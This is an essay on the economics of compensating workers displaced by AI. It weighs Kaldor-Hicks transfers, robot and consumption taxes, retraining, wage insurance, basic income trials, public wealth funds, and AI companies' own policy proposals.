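Tabarrok finds the last row the most surprising. Workers receive less than a quarter of national income, yet a transfer of about 5% of GDP covers their total loss.

Tabarrok's transfers look smaller than the 9% in the extreme scenario mainly because he compensates labour as a whole, not the workers who lose. Suppose AI costs an accountant $20,000 a year and raises an electrician's pay by the same amount. Their combined income hasn't changed, so his method requires no transfer, even though fully compensating the accountant would take $20,000 a year.

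The extreme scenario has the same pattern on a much larger scale. Total labour income is 0.5% above the no-AI path, so by Tabarrok's measure workers need no compensation, while cognitive workers are short by $3.9 trillion. Tabarrok acknowledges that his totals can conceal "big losses in particular occupations". His calculation counters the claim that a falling labour share must make workers poorer as a group, but it doesn't measure how much the accountant would need.

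### When the gain is too small

The first premise, applied to incomes, holds whenever AI raises the country's total income, because the gains to some people then exceed the losses to others. It can fail when machines replace workers without cutting costs much and those workers then struggle to find good jobs.

In the earlier example of so-so automation, self-checkout machines that cost $98 replaced cashiers who cost $100. The $2 saving can cover the cashiers' loss only if they find other work that pays at least $98. If the machines cost $20, work paying as little as $20 would be enough. Ignoring the time they spend looking for work, the rule is:

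**the gain covers the loss if pay in the next job > cost of the machine**

Five years later, the long-serving workers displaced in Pennsylvania were still earning about 25% less than expected. A machine that displaced such workers would have to cut costs by more than 25% for the gains to cover their losses. In the modest scenario, AI cuts the cost of each task it affects by about 26%, which is barely enough. Most people whose tasks AI takes over won't suffer losses that large, but whether the gains could cover the losses depends heavily on what happens to workers afterwards.

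The model leaves out such losses because it assumes that displaced office workers immediately earn the going rate in their new field. Reviewers whose comments appear in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* pointed out that a model can give only a coarse picture of the costs of displacement if it doesn't follow individual workers.

Even with this assumption, restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the extra GDP under the unfavorable combination of assumptions that Korinek and colleagues describe in a footnote.

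The model also leaves out advances in robotics. In the extreme scenario, other workers' pay rises by a third because machines can't do their jobs. If robots became good enough to lay bricks and wire houses, many of these workers would be worse off instead, and the former office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

Weak demand could shrink the gain as well. If millions of unemployed people cut their spending, shops and restaurants would lose customers and lay off workers too. The model leaves out this effect. But it also leaves out what AI does for people at home, such as helping a family fill in its tax return. That benefit is largely not counted in GDP, so the true gain may be larger than the model shows.

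Reviewers disagreed about the scenarios. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would decline at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought even the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data, or that AI might speed up technological progress much more than the model allows.

### Taxing the gain without destroying it

Like Sterri, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI could erode revenue from taxes on labour income just when governments most need money for redistribution. ITIF (2026) considers this highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move into new jobs, as in earlier waves of technological change. It advises governments not to redesign their taxes around a collapse in labour income.

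The three scenarios support ITIF on one point, since total labour income doesn't fall in any of them. But even if revenue doesn't fall, it could still be far less than compensation would cost. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. In the extreme scenario, its revenue would be about $1.7 trillion higher than without AI. That increase, almost all of it from capital, would be less than half of the $3.9 trillion that cognitive workers would lose.

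To raise the rest from capital, the government would have to increase its 15% rate to about 24%. Owners would still have about 60% more after tax than without AI, provided they invested as much as before.

The gains might not be enough to pay for the losses, because taxing them could shrink them. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than without AI because the return on capital has risen from 6.5% to 8.3%. A tax that took the whole increase in the return would remove the reason to build that extra capital, and much of the extra output would disappear. Korinek and Lockwood treat the taxation of fully autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch while leaving enough to breed. The best tax rate then depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

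The damage a tax does also depends on how readily owners expand or reduce their capital. If investors can build data centres quickly, wages end up higher and fewer people need compensation, but a tax on capital discourages more investment. If capital is slow to expand, workers lose more, but much of the owners' extra income is economic rent, which a government can tax with less effect on production. The owners' gains may therefore be easiest to tax when workers most need compensation, unless owners can move their profits abroad.

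The size of the gain determines how wasteful the taxes can be before compensation becomes impossible:

**output the country can afford to lose per dollar paid = gain ÷ loss − 1**

In the extreme scenario, the country could lose up to about $1.80 of output for every dollar it paid to cognitive workers before the gain was used up. In the footnote's case, where compensation takes 84% of the gain, it could lose only 19 cents per dollar paid. Ordinary taxes might well reduce output by that much, so a change can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test even if no real government could fully compensate the losers.

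### Would a government actually pay?

Korinek and colleagues write that transfers as large as 9% of GDP in response to technological change have no precedent, and that compensation after past displacements mostly did not happen on its own. Parliament refused public money to the handloom weavers. After the surge of Chinese imports, public transfers replaced perhaps a sixth of the lost earnings in affected American towns.

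In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) replies that this overstates the problem, because an occupation can shrink through retirement without anyone retraining, as in the earlier example of the truck drivers.

This would help a good deal over ten years but not by 2030, as Tabarrok admits. If a fortieth of cognitive workers retired each year and employers replaced none of them, retirement would remove about 9% of cognitive jobs between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, compared with 21.5% in the extreme scenario.

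Tabarrok adds that the government could provide some of the compensation by cutting taxes on labour and raising taxes on consumption, which owners of capital also pay. With a labour share of 45%, he estimates that shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP. He accepts that people without jobs would still need payments.

He also offers two precedents for large payments. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, during a deep recession. After Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid slaveowners compensation worth roughly 5% of GDP. These cases show that governments can find large sums quickly, but both were temporary. The extreme scenario would require 9% of GDP every year for as long as the losses last.

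The British case is also evidence that compensation follows political power. The slaveowners had influential friends in Parliament and were compensated, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. When weavers petitioned Parliament again in 1834, MPs would not even regulate their wages.

Cognitive workers have much more influence than the weavers had. They make up most of the American workforce, they can vote, and they include lawyers, journalists and civil servants. Politicians could not easily ignore them if nearly a fifth were unemployed. But an electrician whose pay had risen by a third might object to paying for a lawyer's lost salary, especially if the lawyer was still richer. This conflict does not appear in the model because all of its workers start on the same wage.

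Officials would also have trouble deciding how much to pay each person. A laid-off accountant can show what she used to earn, but nobody knows what she would have earned in 2030 without AI. A graduate who never found a job has no lost salary to show. A government could avoid these questions by paying everyone, but then it would spend much of the money on people who had lost nothing.

Judging by history, partial compensation is much more likely than full. Unemployment benefits, pensions and public health insurance would pay out automatically to many of the losers. Covering anything close to their full losses would require a political decision that no country has yet made for workers displaced by machines.

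### What money can replace

A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could make the losers as well off as before by the losers' own standards, which may take more or less than the pay they lost. Suppose a translator loses a job that paid $60,000 a year. If she loved the work, she might need $75,000 a year to feel as well off without it. If she found it tedious, $45,000 and the free time might be enough. The 9% transfer replaces lost wages, so it could be too small for people who valued their work or larger than necessary for people who would rather not work.

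People have generally welcomed working less when they kept their jobs and their incomes rose. Tabarrok told Fortune (2026) that Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, a fall of roughly 40%, without a matching rise in unemployment. He argues that 40% unemployment and a three-day week reduce work by the same amount.

The same cut in total hours affects people differently depending on how it is shared. If ten people each work five days a week, the firm can remove 20 of their 50 days by dismissing four of them or by giving all ten a three-day week. The four dismissed workers would lose their colleagues, their routine and the chance to become better at their jobs, while a three-day week would let all ten keep some of each. The fall in hours since 1870 is evidence about shorter hours for people who keep their jobs, so it can't show that a payment would satisfy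 a dismissed worker.

Fortune also reports the opposite worry, that abundance could leave people rootless, citing countries where many young men have nothing to do. That example doesn't separate the effect of having no work from the effects of having little money or few prospects. Many retired people live happily without paid work, but they usually chose to stop, have a secure income and don't expect to build a career. Even if the government replaces the salary of a 30-year-old programmer whose skills have lost their value, she didn't choose to stop and still expected to build a career.

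When the handloom weavers gave up the loom, they lost pay, and they also lost the chance to work at home beside their children and set their own hours. A payment equal to their lost wages would have kept their families fed and might have let some of them stay at home, but it couldn't have created demand for their skill.

Sharing the remaining work could preserve more of what people value in their jobs. In Tabarrok's techno-optimist case, workers' total income before any transfer is about 19% below the no-AI path. If everyone could work half as many hours without reducing that total, hourly pay would be about 62% above the no-AI path, and the transfer of 5.3% of GDP would make up the shortfall in income. Shorter hours would suit a nurse who wanted more time with her children, but they would do less for a translator whose customers had stopped paying for human translation.

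## Ways to share or reduce the costs

A government can reduce the losses from automation by slowing it down or helping people change jobs. It can also pay people who lose income, or give everyone a share in the machines. Some of these measures suit losses that last only a few years but would fail people whose work never comes back.

### Taxing automation

Economists usually oppose taxes on tools because they raise the cost of everything made with those tools. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) support a temporary robot tax to help workers who are too old to change occupation. In their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and can't switch later. Taxing robots supports demand for routine workers, and therefore their pay. The best tax rate is about 5% in the first decade and about 2% in the second, and it falls to zero once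 these workers have retired. Young people can anticipate automation when they choose an occupation, so a permanent tax would only encourage them to train for work that machines will soon do.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) used measurements of how robots had changed pay at different income levels to estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7% of their value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is still rising. One reason is that when the robot industry is large, a tax on it reduces output more for each dollar it adds to low pay.

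In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi start from the fact that displaced workers often can't borrow. A bookkeeper who could earn $60,000 after two years of retraining may have only $3,000 in savings, and no bank will lend against her future salary. Firms ignore this when deciding how fast to automate. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation while people change jobs makes the economy more efficient, even if the government doesn't want to redistribute income. This reason for slowing automation no longer applies once people have changed jobs.

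*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a different case for a tax, based on lost customer spending. Suppose ten companies sell to one another's workers. Replacing a team of workers saves a company $10,000 a year, but the team then spends less, which costs each of the ten companies $2,000 in profit. The company that replaces its team is still $8,000 better off. If all ten do it, each saves $10,000 but loses $20,000. A tax of $18,000 per replaced team, equal to the harm done to the other nine companies, would stop them.

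In that model, only an automation tax fully corrects the problem. Retraining and giving workers shares in companies help partly, because they restore some of the lost spending. A basic income supports people who lose out, but neither it nor a tax on capital income changes each company's reason to automate. The argument is weaker if owners spend their savings on the same companies' products, since the companies then lose fewer sales.

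A 1% to 5% tax on automation would mainly stop "so-so" automation, which is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces. A 5% tax would raise the cost of a $98 self-checkout service to about $103, so a supermarket would keep its $100 cashiers. An AI that did the same work for $64 would cost about $67 after tax, so the cashiers would still lose their jobs. Stopping a strong wave of automation would take a much higher tax, which would also reduce output much more.

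The practical objection to a robot tax is that nobody can say exactly what counts as a robot. A spreadsheet replaces clerks too, and a firm may use the same AI model to replace one employee and train another. A milder reform would remove the existing tax advantages of machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that American taxes took at least 25% of the return to labour but only about 5% of the return to equipment and software.

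### Retraining, relocation and wage insurance

The results of retraining depend heavily on the programme. In a large American trial of federal job services, published by the research firm Mathematica, career counselling and help with job searches raised earnings modestly, but offering money for training added little within 30 months.

Programmes that train people for particular employers or industries have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, by Katz and colleagues, reviews trials in which such programmes raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%. These programmes served low-paid workers and screened applicants, so they may do less for a 55-year-old accountant whose old salary was far higher than the pay in any job a short course leads to.

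Better evidence on displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for people who lost jobs to imports. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares similar workers who did and did not get help, using the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. The gain could fade sooner if AI became able to do the workers' new jobs too.

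Relocation grants help when jobs exist somewhere else. Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2017), in *The Return to Labor Market Mobility*, found that unemployed Germans who moved with a subsidy got better-paid and more stable jobs. Such a grant might have helped spinners' families in Suffolk, but it would do less for a translator, because AI can replace translators in every city at once.

Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job after losing their old one. The American scheme covered half of the drop in pay for workers aged 50 and over, up to $10,000 within two years. If a worker's pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000, the scheme paid $500 a month and reached its limit after 20 months. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that the scheme got people back to work sooner. It also paid for itself,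 because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax. Anthropic includes wage insurance in its policy framework but notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Even a successful scheme covers little of a lasting loss. If this worker's pay stayed $12,000 a year lower for ten years, he would lose $120,000 and receive $10,000 from the scheme.

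### Unemployment benefits and basic income

Unemployment insurance already sends money to people soon after they lose their jobs. Studies that Anthropic cites found that extending benefits in the United States during the 2008 recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, which is the usual objection to the program. Stopping benefits clearly does harm. Ganong and Noel (2019) found that households cut their spending by about 12% when benefits ran out.

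The larger problem is that graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. Anthropic suggests monthly payments for these graduates after they have searched for work for some time, and for workers whose benefits have run out. If unemployment lasted for years, the proposal would gradually move everyone to the same basic payment, because it becomes harder to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cashier.

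A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of GDP. Taxes could take some of this back from people with high incomes.

AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* states a common objection to universal basic income in its title. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest tests of this objection. It gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that people who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less, earned about $1,500 a year less, excluding the payments, and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They did not find noticeably better jobs.

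People who received payments did work less, but each dollar they received reduced their own earnings by only about 12 cents. In a German trial, 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as people who got nothing. The group was small, and everyone in it was aged 21 to 40 and lived alone.

Neither trial shows what would happen if the payments were permanent and universal, or if the recipients' occupations had disappeared. In an economy with few jobs, it would do less harm if fewer people looked for work. Korinek and Lockwood note that tying payments to work then makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships or a structure to the day.

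A negative income tax costs less because the payment shrinks as earnings rise. One version would be:

**payment = $12,000 − half of earnings**

A negative income tax pays people with low earnings. If it paid $12,000 to someone with no earnings and 50 cents less for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would get $7,000, and payments would stop at earnings of $24,000. An accountant whose salary fell from $80,000 to $40,000 would get nothing, though she had lost far more than many people who received payments. Wage insurance is meant for losses like hers, because it protects people from a fall in income rather than from poverty.

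### Public funds, shares and computing power

If automation moves income from workers to owners, a government can also give more people a share of ownership. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that the yearly dividend from Alaska's oil fund had no effect on how many Alaskans worked, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' extra spending created jobs, which may have offset any wish to work less.

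Alaska's Permanent Fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or roughly $110,000 per resident, but each resident received a dividend of only $1,000 that year because most of what the state withdraws from the fund pays for its budget. To pay every American $10,000 a year from a fund earning 4%, the United States would need about $85 trillion, more than two and a half times its GDP. Building such a fund would take decades unless the government took shares directly from their owners.

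A fund also leaves people dependent on politicians. In 2016 Alaska's governor halved the dividend to save money. If people own shares themselves, politicians can't take them away as easily, but the owners may sell them for too little. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a laid-off worker from selling her shares to pay the rent.

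Altman has suggested giving everyone a slice of the computing power that runs advanced AI, which they could use, sell or give away. The slice's value would depend on how the government defined it. An hour a day on a particular chip would lose value as better chips arrived, while a fixed fraction of all computing power would grow with the industry. But somebody would have to make the owners of the computing power hand over that fraction every year.

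*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains why ownership might matter more as AI improves. Production needs thinking, which people or AI can do, and physical equipment, which includes computers and robots. Once AI can do all the essential thinking and copies of it are plentiful, equipment limits growth, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that spread the income from equipment would reduce inequality permanently. They favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in companies, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and grows with capital income.

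### Raising money when wages shrink

Higher taxes on wages cannot make up for a very low labour share. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on labour could raise:

**maximum revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)**

Here ε is the percentage by which people increase their work when their take-home pay rises by 1%. The table uses 0.5 as an illustration.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
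|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

American governments together collect about 25% of GDP in tax. If the labour share fell below about 29%, taxes on wages alone could not raise that much. The labour share in Tabarrok's techno-optimist case is even lower.

Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to taxes on consumption. A 25% sales tax takes as much from a worker as a 20% tax on her wages, since $100 of pay buys goods worth $80 in both cases. But the sales tax also reaches people who live on wealth, because they pay it when they spend. A sales tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to raise all of today's American tax revenue.

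A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. With a 25% sales tax, $100 buys $80 of goods today. If it is saved for a year at 5% interest, it buys $84 of goods, still 5% more. A 40% tax on the interest would cut that reward to 3%, so people would save and invest less.

The main objection to a consumption tax is that poor people spend nearly everything they earn, so they would pay a larger share of their income than the rich. To offset this, Korinek and Lockwood propose returning the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. Suppose the tax is 25% and the payment is $8,000. A porter who buys $20,000 of goods pays $5,000 in tax and is $3,000 better off, while an owner who buys $200,000 of goods pays $50,000 and is $42,000 worse off. The tax would be harder on a retired couple with modest savings, who paid tax on their wages while they worked and would pay again when they spent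 their savings.

Governments could also tax economic rent more heavily. Suppose an investor needs a return of at least 8% to build a data centre but earns 20% because computing power is scarce. The first 8% is the normal return, and the other 12% is economic rent. The investor would still build if a tax took half of the rent, leaving 14%, but not if it took two thirds of the whole return, leaving less than 7%.

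Tax officials can't easily tell windfall profits from the returns investors need to justify the risk. If nine AI start-ups fail and the tenth makes a fortune, much of that fortune may be what persuaded investors to fund all ten. One solution is for the government to let companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once, refund the tax value of their losses and stop them from deducting interest. At a 50% rate, the government in effect pays half of the cost and receives half of the proceeds, so any project worth building without the tax is still worth building with it. Refunding the losses of failed companies would be unpopular, and some companies would invent losses to claim refunds.

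The same reasoning applies to a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would charge it only when a person uses AI for private purposes, such as planning a holiday. A bakery that used AI to plan its deliveries would pay nothing, because taxing it would raise the price of bread. Korinek and Lockwood consider only how to raise revenue and deliberately leave aside taxes meant to change what companies build, so their proposal need not contradict the case for taxing automation.

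They recommend a different system for a later stage, in which AI systems run much of the economy and use much of its output to expand. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy to tax. The government would have to tax AI capital directly, including computers and robots. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is about 4% of the capital's value each year.

### How much compensation costs as AI improves

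*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* shows that the tax needed depends on what the government promises. In its model, AI replaces some workers while others build the AI. In the example below, both groups are the same size and everyone earned $100 a day before AI.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of displaced workers | $90 | $70 | $50 |
| Pay of AI builders | $120 | $200 | $1,000 |
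| Tax on builders to restore displaced workers' $100 | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| Tax on builders to give both groups equal incomes | 13% | 33% | 48% |

Restoring displaced workers' old incomes eventually gets easier, because the builders' pay grows faster than the workers' losses. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising. The model assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work, so it understates how hard it would be to do either.

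It also shows that if one company controls AI, its profits are at first smaller than the displaced workers' losses, so the government has to tax the engineers as well to compensate the workers. Profits alone are enough only later, after the first workers have lost their jobs.

### Is the tax base really in danger?

The think tank ITIF advises against redesigning taxes. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026) supports this advice by calculating how far the labour share would have to fall before federal tax revenue dropped below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. The share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% if the fall happened within one year, or to about 21% if it took ten years, because economic growth would add revenue in the meantime.

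The calculation sets a low standard. ITIF's growth rate of roughly 4.5% a year includes inflation because it is based on current dollars. At 2% a year, which is closer to growth after inflation, the same method would put the danger point after ten years at about 39%. Even then, revenue would only match today's, while a larger and older population would need more public services. But ITIF is too cautious in leaving out any tax on the income that moves from workers to capital.

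ITIF is right that a modest fall in the labour share would not bankrupt the government. It also warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research, and help China. That is a good argument against taxing normal returns, but a much weaker one against taxing economic rent or consumption.

Growth may also help the budget less than it first appears to. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a mild scenario in which AI makes GDP 16% larger after thirty years and everyone's income rises in proportion. American federal debt would then be about 136% of GDP, rather than the officially projected 175%.

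Thirty points of that 39-point improvement come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. For example, pensions already in payment rise with prices rather than wages, so retired people would fall further behind workers. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would allow this, since most kinds of spending have kept pace with GDP for decades. If voters insisted that spending continue to keep pace, much of the improvement would disappear, and the government would have less to spend on displaced workers.

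### Matching the measure to the loss

Anthropic's framework adds measures as unemployment rises. At around 5%, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules that slow the pace of displacement. If unemployment passed any previous peak, it would consider a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes, but it does not yet endorse any of them. Anthropic also warns that some early measures could do harm if demand for labour fell permanently, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job.

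| | If the losses pass | If the losses last |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Gives workers time to retire or move | Costs more output and protects fewer people |
| Retraining and relocation | Help if other occupations are hiring | Help little if few occupations are |
| Wage insurance | Gets people back to work sooner | Ends long before the loss does |
| Unemployment insurance | Pays for a longer job search | Runs out, unless it becomes a permanent basic payment |
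| Basic income | Spends a lot on people who lost nothing | Reaches people whom no employer needs |
| Public funds and shares | Grow too slowly to help | Pay more as capital earns more |

Unemployment insurance is the safest place to start, since it helps in the first case and can become a permanent program in the second. Public funds are the hardest to time because they have to begin years before anyone knows whether the country will need them. An unneeded fund would still belong to the public, though.

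Experts who compare whole packages of policies reach different answers partly because they use different standards. Growiec and colleagues look mainly at inequality and leave out how much each tax would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood include that effect, which is why they put consumption taxes before capital taxes. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies by whether they protect people's welfare, give them agency, work across different scenarios and are feasible. A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies and recommends a phased plan built around a negative income tax. It used a team of AI agents for the assessment, so its ranking is a structured opinion and adds no new evidence about how the policies work.

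### Proposals from AI companies

Several of these packages come from companies they would affect. Imas directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind. OpenAI has called for governments to rely more on capital taxes, including possible measures aimed at AI profits. Amodei said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies".

Anthropic's framework says the company is willing to pay its fair share, but the timing it proposes favors the company. Taxpayers would fund most of what the framework recommends now, and it reserves taxes on AI use for an unprecedented crisis. It also suggests putting shares in AI companies into the investment accounts but doesn't say whether the government would buy the shares or the companies would give them up. If the government bought them at the market price, the companies' owners would lose nothing.

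Anthropic supports slowing job displacement only if the rules apply to every firm. That condition is reasonable, since a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, but it also means that Anthropic need not slow down until a government acts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced $350 million in related investments, including $200 million for research to test promising policies. Good trials would be useful whoever paid for them, provided that independent researchers chose the questions and published the results.

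### What governments have enacted

Governments have done much less than these plans propose. A 2025 American law gives each child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in an account invested in shares. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, that deposit would be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to adults, starting with young people entering the workforce and workers in occupations exposed to automation.

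The same law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, and they can still deduct much of the interest on loans to buy it. This makes machines cheaper relative to workers. South Korea moved slightly in the other direction in 2018, when it reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, though it added no new tax.

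Taxes on AI use, national wealth funds and broad share ownership were still proposals in the United States when Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* reviewed the options in June 2026. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which included the wage insurance scheme that had paid for itself, has been closed to newly displaced workers since July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.
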